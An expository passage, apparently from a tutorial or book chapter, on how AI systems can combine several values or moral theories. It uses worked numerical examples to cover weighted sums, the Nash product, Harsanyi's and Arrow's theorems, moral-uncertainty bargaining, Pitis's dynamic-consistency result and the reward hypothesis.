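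Conditions that sound harmless can rule out familiar rules. One of Baum and Slavkovik's minimal conditions for combining values is that an additional favourable score always improves an option. This rules out judging an option by its lowest score, because adding a score can never raise the lowest one. It also rules out averaging, because a favourable score below the current average lowers the average.

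### Whether separate decisions give the joint result

We can test a rule by applying it to each decision separately, then to all the combinations at once. Suppose a city's planning system chooses one project for the north and one for the south. It scores each project on air quality and road safety, in that order, and the scores add across the two decisions. The northern projects score (10,0), (4,4) and (0,5), and the southern projects score (5,0), (4,4) and (0,10).

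The Nash product multiplies each option's gains over a fallback point, which here is building nothing, or (0,0). In the north, the products are 0, 16 and 0, so the rule picks (4,4). The table compares this rule with four others.

| Rule | North alone | South alone | Total | Joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | (10,0) | (0,10) | (10,10) | (10,10) |
| Nash product | (4,4) | (4,4) | (8,8) | (10,10) |
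| Highest score for the worse-off value | (4,4) | (4,4) | (8,8) | (10,10) |
| Strict priority for air quality | (10,0) | (5,0) | (15,0) | (15,0) |
| Equal-weight sum, with each value rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | (4,4) | (4,4) | (8,8) | (10,10) |

A total of (10,10) is better than (8,8) for both air quality and safety. The Nash product also ranks it higher when applied to the totals, since 10 × 10 = 100 and 8 × 8 = 64. But applying the Nash product to each project separately leads to (8,8), because it favors giving up 6 points of air quality for 4 of safety in the north, and 6 points of safety for 4 of air quality in the south. Tversky and Kahneman's students made a similar mistake when they chose two gambles that looked sensible separately but were dominated as a pair.

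A weighted sum avoids this mistake if its weights are all positive and stay the same across decisions, because a total that is higher on both values always has a higher weighted sum. The last row of the table shows why the weights have to stay the same. Air quality scores in the north run from 0 to 10 and safety scores from 0 to 5, so rescaling turns (4,4) into 0.4 and 0.8. These add up to 1.2, which is higher than the other two projects' sums of 1 each. Rescaling makes a point of safety count twice as much as a point of air quality in the north and half as much in the south.

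A designer who uses the 0-to-1 convention from *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* should therefore set each range once for the whole set of decisions. A training procedure that rescales each value's scores separately for every prompt has the same fault as the planning system.

### What a weighted sum gives up

Now suppose the north and the south each offer only (10,0) or (0,9). A sum with equal weights picks (10,0) both times, for a total of (20,0), and the roads become no safer. The joint Nash product picks each option once, for a total of (10,9), because 10 × 9 = 90 and the other totals have a product of zero.

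Changing the weights doesn't solve this. If air quality has more than 9/19 of the total weight, (20,0) has the highest weighted sum, and if it has less, (0,18) does. At exactly 9/19, all the combinations tie. No weights give (10,9) a higher sum than both of the others, although many people would prefer it to leaving one value with nothing.

The designer can represent that preference by giving each value diminishing returns. For example, if overall utility is the square root of total air quality plus the square root of total safety, (10,9) is worth about 6.2, (20,0) about 4.5 and (0,18) about 4.2. But an extra point of air quality in the south is then worth less if the north already has a lot, so the system has to choose the two projects together.

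*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) makes a similar complaint about using a weighted sum to combine moral theories in a single decision. The sum tends to pick extreme options and often can't pick a compromise at all. If the middle project in the north were (4,2) instead of (4,4), at least one of (10,0) and (0,5) would have a higher sum whatever the weights.

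This complaint is less convincing when the same kind of decision comes up repeatedly. Five compromises of (4,2) total (20,10), while two projects of (10,0) and three of (0,5) total (20,15). Compromising within every decision can therefore achieve less than compromising across decisions. Maximizing a weighted sum won't necessarily produce the better mixture, though, because fixed weights usually favor the same extreme project all five times.

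All of this assumes that points for a value are interchangeable between decisions. They may not be, because a safe crossing in the south doesn't protect a child in the north. If the designer counts safety in each district as a separate value, the choice is between scoring 4 on all four values and scoring 10 on two and 0 on the other two, and neither option dominates the other. A minimum standard for every decision then makes sense. It is often right to count individual rights separately in this way, since protecting one person's privacy doesn't compensate another person for losing theirs.

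### Why the rule has to be a weighted sum

Separate choices agree with the joint choice for every set of options only if the ranking of the south's projects doesn't depend on what was built in the north. The northern project adds the same scores to every total we compare, so adding the same scores to two options must never change which one ranks higher. The Nash product fails this condition. It ranks (4,4) above (0,10), by 16 to 0, but after we add (10,0) to both, it ranks (14,4) below (10,10), by 56 to 100.

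Suppose a rule meets this condition and gives a complete and transitive ranking in which more of either value is better. Suppose also that the ranking is continuous, so that if one total is better than another, it stays better after a small enough change in the scores. Then the rule is a weighted sum.

1. Some amount of safety, r, is exactly as good as one point of air quality. By continuity, a small enough fraction of a point of air quality is worth less than one point of safety. Adding up these comparisons shows that enough safety outweighs a full point of air quality. As we increase the amount of safety from zero, it goes from worse to better than that point without a jump, so at some amount the two are equal.
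2. Since (1,0) is as good as (0,r), adding (1,0) to both shows that (2,0) is as good as (1,r). Adding (0,r) to both instead shows that (1,r) is as good as (0,2r). Two points of air quality are therefore worth 2r points of safety, and the same argument works for any whole number.
3. Half a point of air quality must be worth r/2. If it were worth more, two halves would be worth more than r. The same reasoning covers every other fraction, and continuity covers the remaining numbers.
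4. Any total (x,y) is therefore as good as (0, rx + y). Since more safety is better, the rule ranks totals by rx + y, which is a weighted sum.

With more than two values, the same steps give each value its own weight. The weights can be any positive numbers, so a designer can't use the argument to work out how much air quality a point of safety is worth.

Strict priority passes the test without being a weighted sum. It ranks totals by air quality and uses safety only to break exact ties, and adding the same scores to both sides changes neither comparison. But it isn't continuous. Totals of (0.001,0) and (0.000001,0) both rank above (0,1000), but (0,0) ranks below it. When results are uncertain, almost every option affects the expected score for the first value, so the second hardly ever matters.

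Designers may try to make strict priority less extreme by treating differences below some threshold as ties. The rule can then give different results when decisions are made separately and when they are made jointly. Suppose a system ranks air quality above safety but ignores any loss of air quality below 1 point. In each of ten separate decisions, it accepts a loss of 0.9 points for a tiny gain in safety. Together, these choices lower air quality by 9 points, a loss the same rule would reject in a joint decision.

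### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion in 1955 without assuming that scores add across decisions. His theorem combines the utilities of different people and relies on lotteries. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents it, the theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The social ranking, which says what is better overall, also satisfies these axioms.
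- The Pareto condition holds for both certain outcomes and lotteries. If everyone is indifferent between two options, they are equally good. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the first is better.

It follows that we can choose the utility scales so that social utility is the sum of everyone's utilities. If the scales are already fixed, social utility is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. A designer can apply the theorem to a system's values by replacing each person with a value and each person's utility with that value's score.

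The Pareto condition is strong enough to support this conclusion when we apply it to lotteries. Otherwise it seems too weak. It doesn't settle, for instance, whether to kill one person and use their organs to save ten, because the people involved rank the options differently.

Suppose that, for two people, utilities of (20,0) and (0,20) are equally good overall. A fair coin toss between these outcomes gives each person an expected utility of 10, so both are indifferent between the toss and (10,10) for certain. By the Pareto condition, the toss is as good as (10,10). The social ranking also follows expected utility, so the toss is as good as either of its two equally good outcomes. Therefore (20,0) is as good as (10,10), and equality has no value of its own.

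Someone who values equality can reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. Both people may be indifferent beforehand between the toss and (10,10), but the toss is certain to leave one of them with nothing, which could make it worse overall. One can also reject expected utility for the social ranking. Tossing a coin for an indivisible prize seems fairer than handing it to one person, so the toss may be better than both of its outcomes, which would violate the independence axiom.

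Another objection is that the Pareto condition makes everything except people's utilities irrelevant. Many people think an outcome can be worse because it involves human rights violations or animal suffering, even if everybody is indifferent. This objection is easier to answer when a designer applies the theorem to values instead of people, because the designer can add the missing concern to the list of values. But the theorem then supports adding up the values only if the list is complete.

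The theorem also leaves the weights open. Because the unit of each scale is arbitrary, even an equal-weight sum doesn't establish that a unit on one person's scale matters as much as a unit on another's. The lotteries also have chances that everybody agrees on. (The next section covers what happens when values have different discount factors, or when a rule like the Nash product averages over chance.)

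### Uncertainty between moral theories

A developer who is unsure which moral theory is right can also use a weighted sum. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, the developer multiplies each theory's score for an option by their credence in that theory (how likely they think it is to be correct), adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Newberry and Ord compare this method with simpler rules, using the example of Kira ordering dinner.

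| Theory | Kira's credence | Permitted dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates counts | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine with clams, lentil curry |

If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, at 50%. Neither rule depends on how much is at stake. Kira would enjoy the curry slightly less, but under two theories the slaughter of a pig is a serious harm, and another forbids eating it. Newberry and Ord expect maximising expected choiceworthiness to favour the curry.

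Which theory is most likely also depends on how we count theories. Someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, has only 9% in each. If the other 10% is in egoism, following the most likely theory means acting as an egoist.

Expected choiceworthiness is a weighted sum, so it passes the separate-versus-joint test if the scales and credences stay fixed. But there is no agreed way to scale one theory's units of value against another's. One proposal is to rescale the theories so that their scores have the same range or variance across the available options.

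Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, show how a hopeless option can affect this rescaling. Abdullah is choosing between grant applications and is unsure whether all sentient species matter or only humans do.

| Application | All species matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
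| Eradicating a disease that also affects animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives the two theories equal credence and scales them to the same range. Without the migraine research, each column has a range of 10, and eradicating the disease wins with 24 points against 20 for the next best option. Adding the migraine research increases the first column's range to 70. After rescaling, the totals are about 1.14 for the cash and 1.11 for the disease, so Abdullah chooses the cash, even though nobody would fund the migraine research under either theory. He can avoid this by measuring the range only among options that no other option dominates.

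Very high stakes are another problem for expected choiceworthiness. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time, more than a billion for each human. Someone who is almost certain that insects feel nothing may have to devote nearly all their time and money to them, because the tiny chance of being wrong is multiplied by so many insects. Critics call this fanaticism, though Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not sure it is a mistake. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead that suggests avoiding it creates other problems. Every approach to uncertainty is reckless in this way, is too timid about small chances of large gains, or ranks options in a circle.

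### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine an alternative that treats moral theories as parties to a negotiation. For two theories with credences p₁ and p₂, the rule picks the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the option's utilities according to the two theories, and d₁ and d₂ are the utilities of the fallback point. This is the Nash product with credences as exponents. Multiplying one theory's utilities by 100 multiplies every option's product by the same number, so the rule needs no exchange rate between theories. Splitting a theory into several identical versions makes no difference either, because their exponents add up to the original credence.

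The rule needs a fallback point. In a negotiation between people, this is what happens if they fail to agree, but moral theories have no obvious equivalent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several substitutes, including doing nothing, the worst possible result according to each theory, and a lottery in which the option each theory ranks highest has a chance equal to the credence in that theory. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes a version in which a person first divides their resources among the theories in proportion to their credence in each. This suggests using what each share could achieve on its own as the fallback.

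Like the Nash product in the city's planning system, the bargaining rule can give different results when decisions are made separately and when they are made jointly. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die and, independently, whether to donate a fixed sum to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping local homeless people. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The table lists the utilities under total utilitarianism first, then those under common-sense morality.

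| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Donate to help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

Under utilitarianism, the donation matters far more than the killing, and under common-sense morality, the reverse is true. If Jenny makes both decisions together, with −10 as the fallback for both theories, the rule picks (9,9): she lets two people die and donates to reduce extinction risk. If she makes them separately, under the rule she tosses a fair coin for each one. This is because each decision then has only two options, which the theories rank in opposite ways, and the product of the theories' gains is highest when each option has a chance of 1/2. The two tosses make all four combinations equally likely, so Jenny has a 1/4 chance of ending up with (−9,−9), and the average utility under each theory is 0 instead of 9.

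Both theories' utilities are additive across Jenny's two choices. The interaction term for utilitarianism is 10 + (−10) − 9 − (−9) = 0, and for common-sense morality it is (−10) + 10 − 9 − (−9) = 0. The choices don't share a budget or depend on the same chance events, and neither affects the other's options. They are linked only because the bargaining rule doesn't combine the theories' utilities by adding them. A designer can therefore check each value separately, find no interactions, and still get a bad combination of choices by deciding them one at a time.

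If we treat the units in the table as comparable, expected choiceworthiness gives (9,9) either way. Killing one person is better by 1 according to utilitarianism and worse by 19 according to common-sense morality, so Jenny should let the two die. For the donation, utilitarianism has the larger difference, again 19 to 1. But if Jenny rescales the theories separately for each decision, both differences become 1 and the options tie.

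Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is a serious defect that the bargaining rule depends on the size of the decision. Nobody can evaluate all the choices of a lifetime together, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. They also point out that the rule favours options that are reasonably good under every theory, because maximising the product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains.

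This can justify dividing a charity budget. Suppose James has 70% credence in a theory that favours poverty relief and 30% in one that favours animal welfare. If neither has diminishing returns and the fallback is the worst result for each theory, the rule gives 70% of the money to poverty relief and 30% to animals. But a lottery with a 70% chance of giving the whole budget to poverty relief and a 30% chance of giving it to animals is equally good under the rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to divide their donations would accept the lottery as a substitute.

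The bargaining rule resists fanaticism better than expected choiceworthiness does, but not completely. Suppose we have 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another, and two options are ranked in opposite orders on the two theories. The rule can still pick the option that is better according to the unlikely theory if the fallback is extremely bad according to the likely one. For example, suppose the options are the same distance apart on both theories' scales, and the fallback is exactly as bad as the worse option on the unlikely theory. The rule then picks the unlikely theory's option if, on the likely theory, the fallback is below the worse option by more than 99 times the distance between the two options.

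Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. They think the most plausible reason to resist this conclusion is the worry about fanaticism.

### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. He presents this as a metaphor that isn't exactly correct but may point in the right direction. In Newberry and Ord's more specific version, the delegates negotiate, then each votes for one option, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A group with 60% of the delegates has a reason to bargain with the rest, because otherwise it has a 40% chance of losing.

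A real parliament that decided by lottery would sometimes choose an option that almost nobody supported. Newberry and Ord avoid this by making the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, while the option with the most votes actually wins. In Kira's case, they expect the delegates to settle on the curry, since none of them strongly objects to it.

Delegates can also trade votes if the parliament considers several decisions together. In Jenny's case, the utilitarian delegates could agree to let the two people die if the others agreed to support the donation against extinction risk, which would produce (9,9). This trade isn't possible if the parliament deals with the killing first, without knowing that the donation will come up later. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that separate sessions can lead to a sequence of choices that every theory ranks below another available sequence.

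A single session of the parliament covering a whole lifetime would remove this problem, but nobody could work out what it would decide. Newberry and Ord suggest relying on common sense and convening the parliament for reasonably well-defined decisions with significant moral stakes. For an AI system, a designer could start by grouping decisions where the theories favor opposite options but have different amounts at stake, because those offer the largest gains from trade.

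### Voting on one issue at a time

Organisations often combine people's views by holding a separate majority vote on each issue. Suppose three groups of users vote on whether an assistant should have a memory, a voice and web search, and the developer can afford only two of these features. The groups vote YYN, YNY and NYY. Each feature gets two votes, so the result is YYY. No group voted for this combination, and the developer can't afford it, even though each group's ballot was within the budget.

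Voting on whole packages keeps the choice within the budget but can end in a tie, as it does here, where each of these three packages gets one vote. If the groups can score the packages on a common scale, the developer can add up the scores and choose the package with the highest total that fits the budget. The developer must again decide how much one group's points are worth compared with another's.

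Logical connections between issues cause similar failures. Suppose three moderators agree to remove a post if and only if it is both false and harmful. One thinks it is both, another thinks it is false but harmless, and the third thinks it is true but harmful. Two of the three say the post is false and two say it is harmful, but two also vote to keep it. Each moderator's answers are consistent, but the majority answers together break the rule they all accept.

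Separate votes can also make everybody worse off even when no budget or logical connection links the decisions. Suppose each of three features is worth 5 to a different group and −1 to each of the other two, because it clutters their screens. Each feature loses by two votes to one, so everyone gets 0. If the developer added all three, each group would gain 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. Adding the groups' scores gives the right answer even one feature at a time, because each feature has a total of 3. Majority voting ignores how much each group gains or loses, so with it the groups could get the same result only by trading votes across the three decisions.

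Majority votes between pairs of options can even form a cycle. Newberry and Ord show this for a parliament with three equally likely theories, which rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A system that voted separately on each proposed change could replace A with C, C with B, and then B with A.

Kenneth Arrow proved that such difficulties are not specific to majority voting. If there are at least three options and people may rank them in any way, no rule can turn their rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting all three of these conditions:

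- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Baum and Slavkovik conclude that developers have to choose which conditions matter most in each context. Many developers already use an aggregation rule without describing it as one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which Baum and Slavkovik regard as an implicit form of social choice. If the developer simply pools the judgements, a group that supplies twice as many may get about twice the influence, although nobody decided that it should.

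Some choices arguably shouldn't go through a collective rule. Baum and Slavkovik borrow Amartya Sen's condition that certain matters are for the individual to decide, although Sen proved that this can conflict with the Pareto condition. Someone who considers nudity wrong may want their own phone to block such images, and a rule that combined all users' views would override that wish. A public platform's moderation system can't decide separately for each user whether the "Napalm Girl" post stays up, but it can let users hide the photograph.

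## Keeping combined values consistent over time and under chance

A system that uses a weighted sum with fixed weights makes the same choices whether it makes its decisions separately or jointly. If the values have different discount factors, their relative weights change over time, and the system can repeatedly make sensible plans without ever carrying them out.

### Work, play and the plan that never starts

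*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares mostly about today's fun. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

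| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow, so the agent plays. The next day its situation is unchanged, so the same table applies and it puts off work again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

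Today, the agent values a day of play tomorrow at 0.25 and a day of work tomorrow at 0.27, so it wants to work tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, it values play at 0.5 and work at 0.3, so it wants to play. The agent lacks dynamic consistency, the property that a plan preferred now is still preferred when the time comes to carry it out.

The designer could give both objectives the same discount factor. The agent would then stick to its plan, but the plan would be to play forever, since play gives more reward per day. The designer would also have to increase the weight on work for the agent to do any. A common discount factor can be hard to justify when the objectives belong to different people. Pitis gives the example of a household robot that serves a married couple, Alice and Bob, who may not be equally patient.

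### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights solves this problem in general. The theorem is about prospects, each of which consists of a starting state and a policy the agent follows from there. It uses four axioms:

- Expected utility: preferences between lotteries over prospects satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Dynamic consistency: if two plans start with the same action, the agent ranks them today as it will rank what remains of them after that action.
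- Pareto indifference: if every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined ranking.
- Two technical conditions: the method must work for any objectives that satisfy the first two axioms (unrestricted domain), and each objective must be able to affect the combined ranking (sensitivity).

If there are three policies, none of which is a lottery between the other two, no combined ranking satisfies all four axioms for every set of objectives. The proof for two objectives has five steps.

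1. Take two plans that start with the same action and differ from tomorrow on. Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which the rest of the first plan will be better tomorrow, according to each objective.
2. The first two axioms imply that a plan's value is today's reward plus a discount factor times the value of the rest. Today's rewards cancel, so the plans now differ by γ₁D₁ for one objective and γ₂D₂ for the other.
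3. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum of the two, apart from a constant. The combined difference today is therefore w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.
4. The combined ranking must be dynamically consistent too, so it has its own discount factor γ. The same difference must equal γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).
5. Now choose plans for which D₂ is zero and D₁ is not. Comparing steps 3 and 4 gives γ₁ = γ. Plans for which only D₁ is zero give γ₂ = γ. The two discount factors must therefore be equal, but unrestricted domain allows them to differ.

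The plans in step 5 exist because a plan can include a lottery. If the second objective ranks a plan between two others, some lottery between those two is exactly as good as that plan by that objective.

The theorem doesn't apply when all objectives share a discount factor. Pitis also extends it to systems that choose at random, such as language models, but offers this extension for practical use and doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

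### A reward that remembers the past

The proof assumes that the weights stay the same over time, whatever the agent does. Pitis drops this assumption. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor and divides the result by the combined discount factor.

In the example, let both weights start at 1 and the combined discount factor be 1. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before starting work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work. The last two plans in the table also differ by 0.02, so the agent now judges those plans as it did the day before.

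The combined reward is no longer Markovian, because it depends on more than the present state and action. For example, the same day of play adds 0.5 on the first day and 0.25 on the second. The agent needs to store only one extra number per objective, rather than its whole history. If the designer includes these numbers in the state, the reward is Markovian again and standard planning methods work.

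The axioms don't determine the combined discount factor. Pitis mentions using the highest individual factor, or rescaling the weights so they always add up to 1, but leaves the choice open and warns against accepting a method just because it seems to work. In this example, the choice makes no difference as long as the agent follows the rule exactly, because it changes both weights by the same proportion.

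### Commitment and historical discounting

The repaired agent follows the first day's plan forever, which economists call a first-period dictatorship. Following one fixed plan seems reasonable for a person who wants to stop procrastinating, but less so for an AI system that will serve several generations of users. Pitis argues that the current generation shouldn't have to follow its ancestors' preferences.

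Treating every day equally can also rule out an improvement that makes no day worse. The best policy that does the same thing every day is to work forever, which has a value of 3.00 when evaluated on any day. Playing on the first day only would raise that day's value to 3.20 and leave every later day's at 3.00, but a rule that requires the same action every day forbids this exception.

Pitis proposes two compromises. The first is to commit for N steps and then reset the weights. Judged on the first day, an agent that plays once and works for thirty days is already better off than if it worked forever, whatever happens afterwards. If the agent resets its weights every ten days, it plays on one day in ten, and the plan is worth about 3.04 at each reset. If it resets every eight days or fewer, the plan is worth less than the 3.00 from steady work. Under this method, the agent is inconsistent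 at each reset, and its preferences on the days in between are ignored.

The second compromise, historical discounting, gradually reduces the influence of past preferences. After each step, an objective's new weight is

η × (old weight × its discount factor / combined discount factor) + (1 − η) × its original weight.

If η = 1, the agent follows the first day's plan forever, and if η = 0, it forgets the past and procrastinates. With a combined discount factor of 0.9, the agent plays once and then works if η is above 0.9. Between 0.6 and 0.9, it plays for a few days before starting work, and below 0.6 it never starts. With a combined factor of 1, these thresholds rise to about 0.91 and 0.67, so the choice that the axioms leave open affects behaviour here.

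Pitis also tests historical discounting when preferences change. Over the first ten steps, the agent gradually stops valuing constant play and starts valuing occasional play, which gives a reward only after a long enough break.

| η | What the agent does | Value from the first day's point of view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
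| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the loss on the first day is only 0.002, but the agent takes fifty days to act on its new preference. A designer who expects users to change their minds soon should choose a lower η. Historical discounting gives up a little dynamic consistency at every step instead of all at once.

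### What the reward hypothesis requires

Pitis's theorem bears on the reward hypothesis, an assumption behind much of reinforcement learning. The hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, says that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out when this is true. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions.

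If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a reward always exists. The designer can define it as the change in the history's utility when one more step is added. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it can require a complete memory. For a Markovian reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Adding a step t at the start of two histories must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step. They prove that the five axioms hold if and only if utility has the form

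u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The work-and-play agent violates the fifth axiom. A single day of play is better than a single day of work by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. After a first day of work, a day of play brings the total to 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 and another day of work brings it to 0.3 + 0.27 = 0.57. The difference is now −0.02, which can't be obtained by multiplying 0.2 by a factor between 0 and 1.

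Some goals can't be expressed as a sum of rewards even without discounting. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that no Markovian reward expresses certain tasks in certain environments, and gave efficient algorithms that find such a reward if there is one. In one type of counterexample, the agent should take different actions in two states, and it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. This is the trip example with the mismatches as the good outcomes, so no sum of separate rewards for the two states can express it. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom too.

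Penalizing variable results causes a similar problem. In another of their examples, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first result always gives a total of exactly 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent has to remember the first result to follow it. The designer can solve this by including that result in the state.

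More memory doesn't help when a goal violates one of the other four axioms. Suppose a courier robot must be as fast as possible while keeping its average safety score at zero or above. The fast route has a speed of 10 and a safety score of −1, the slow route 5 and 0, and staying parked 0 and 1. The robot prefers the slow route to the fast one, because the fast one breaks the safety rule. But a coin toss between the fast route and staying parked has an average safety score of 0 and an average speed of 5. A toss between the slow route and staying parked has an average speed of only 2.5, so the robot prefers the toss that includes the fast route. This reversal violates the independence axiom, and Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on averages can generally cause such violations.

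*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a single reward can't express goals whose values are incomparable or incommensurable, such as a refusal to trade privacy for any amount of convenience. To represent such strict priorities, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop the continuity axiom and use an ordered list of rewards. They show that the best policies under this approach, unlike policies under constraints on averages, keep many useful properties of ordinary reward maximisation. Under uncertainty, however, the lower-priority values still hardly ever affect the choice.

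Other work lets preferences depend on the past while keeping them consistent over time. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) assumes that at each time the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that the agent always agrees with its future self. The agent can then calculate utility backwards from the end, but its rules for combining present with future and for handling risk may depend on the full history. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) let the agent track a running stock, so their work covers goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

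Abel and Ho also warn against combining behaviours instead of goals. If one rat wants a large piece of cheese and a small blue one, and another wants the large piece and a small pink one, averaging their best routes may lead straight to the large piece and miss both small ones. A developer who trains one policy per objective and then blends the policies' actions may make the same mistake, even if the right combined goal is a simple sum.

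### Averaging first or scoring first

A system that doesn't use a weighted sum has to decide whether to average over chance before or after it combines the values. Suppose it judges results by the lower of two scores, and it can choose (4,4) for certain or a coin toss between (10,0) and (0,10). If it averages first, the toss becomes (5,5) and scores 5, so it chooses the toss over (4,4), which scores 4. If it scores each result first, heads and tails both score 0, so the toss averages 0 and it chooses (4,4).

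Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains agents on several rewards at once. Researchers in this field call these two criteria scalarised expected returns (averaging first) and expected scalarised returns (scoring first). The criteria agree when the scoring rule is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. With other rules, each criterion leaves out a difference that may matter.

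| Option | Average first | Score first |
|---|---|---|
| (4,4) for certain | 4 | 4 |
| (10,0) for certain | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between (10,0) and (0,10) | 5 | 0 |
| Coin toss between (10,10) and (0,0) | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the two scores are the welfare of two people. Averaging first treats the two coin tosses as equally good, although the first always gives one person 10 and the other nothing. Scoring first treats the first toss as no better than giving everything to the same person for certain, although the toss gives both people a fair chance.

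Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, prove that no rule other than a sum avoids this choice. They arrange results in a table with a row for each chance event and a column for each person, value or point in time. Two conditions seem harmless. Replacing a row with a better row should improve the table, and so should replacing a column with a better column. But if the ranking is also complete, transitive and continuous, and raising any single entry improves the table, then utility must be a sum over all the entries. Li and colleagues call this the monotonicity problem. (The lower of two scores doesn't always rise when one entry does, but adding a tiny fraction of both scores fixes this without changing the comparisons above.)

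A designer can therefore introduce an interaction between times without noticing. In one of their examples, a manager adds up payments from two years and then gives extra weight to the worse of two equally likely states. Suppose the worse state gets a weight of 0.6 and the better one 0.4. The second year pays 2 in the second state only, and the manager can choose which state brings an extra payment of 1 in the first year. Choosing the first state gives totals of 1 and 2, worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Choosing the second gives 0 and 3, worth 1.2. If the second year pays its 2 in the first state instead, the preference reverses. The manager only wanted to be cautious about risk, but the ranking of first-year payments depends on which state brings the second-year payment.

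When the conditions can't all be met, Li and colleagues recommend keeping the row condition for risk, which means scoring first. Rows can't affect each other because only one of them will happen, unlike two people or two years, which both exist. This supports choosing (4,4) for a single decision.

The recommendation is less clear if the system repeats the decision and only the totals matter. Taking (4,4) a hundred times gives (400,400). A hundred independent tosses average 500 points on each value, and the lower of the two totals averages about 460. From sixteen repetitions on, the average lower total is higher with the tosses than with (4,4). A system that scores first therefore has to score the totals of the whole set of decisions, for the same reason as the city's planning system.

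### The money pump against averaging first

Averaging first violates the independence axiom because it ranks both (10,0) and (0,10) below (4,4) but ranks the toss between them above (4,4). The standard objection is that a trader can exploit such a system with a money pump, a series of trades that the system accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off for certain.

Suppose the system holds (4,4), and a trader offers the toss in exchange, for a fee of half a point on each value. The toss minus the fee averages (4.5,4.5), so the system accepts. After the coin lands, it holds (9.5,−0.5) or (−0.5,9.5), and either one scores −0.5. The trader now offers (4,4) back for another half point on each value. The system accepts again, because the net result of (3,3) scores 3, and it ends up with one point less on each value than it had at the start.

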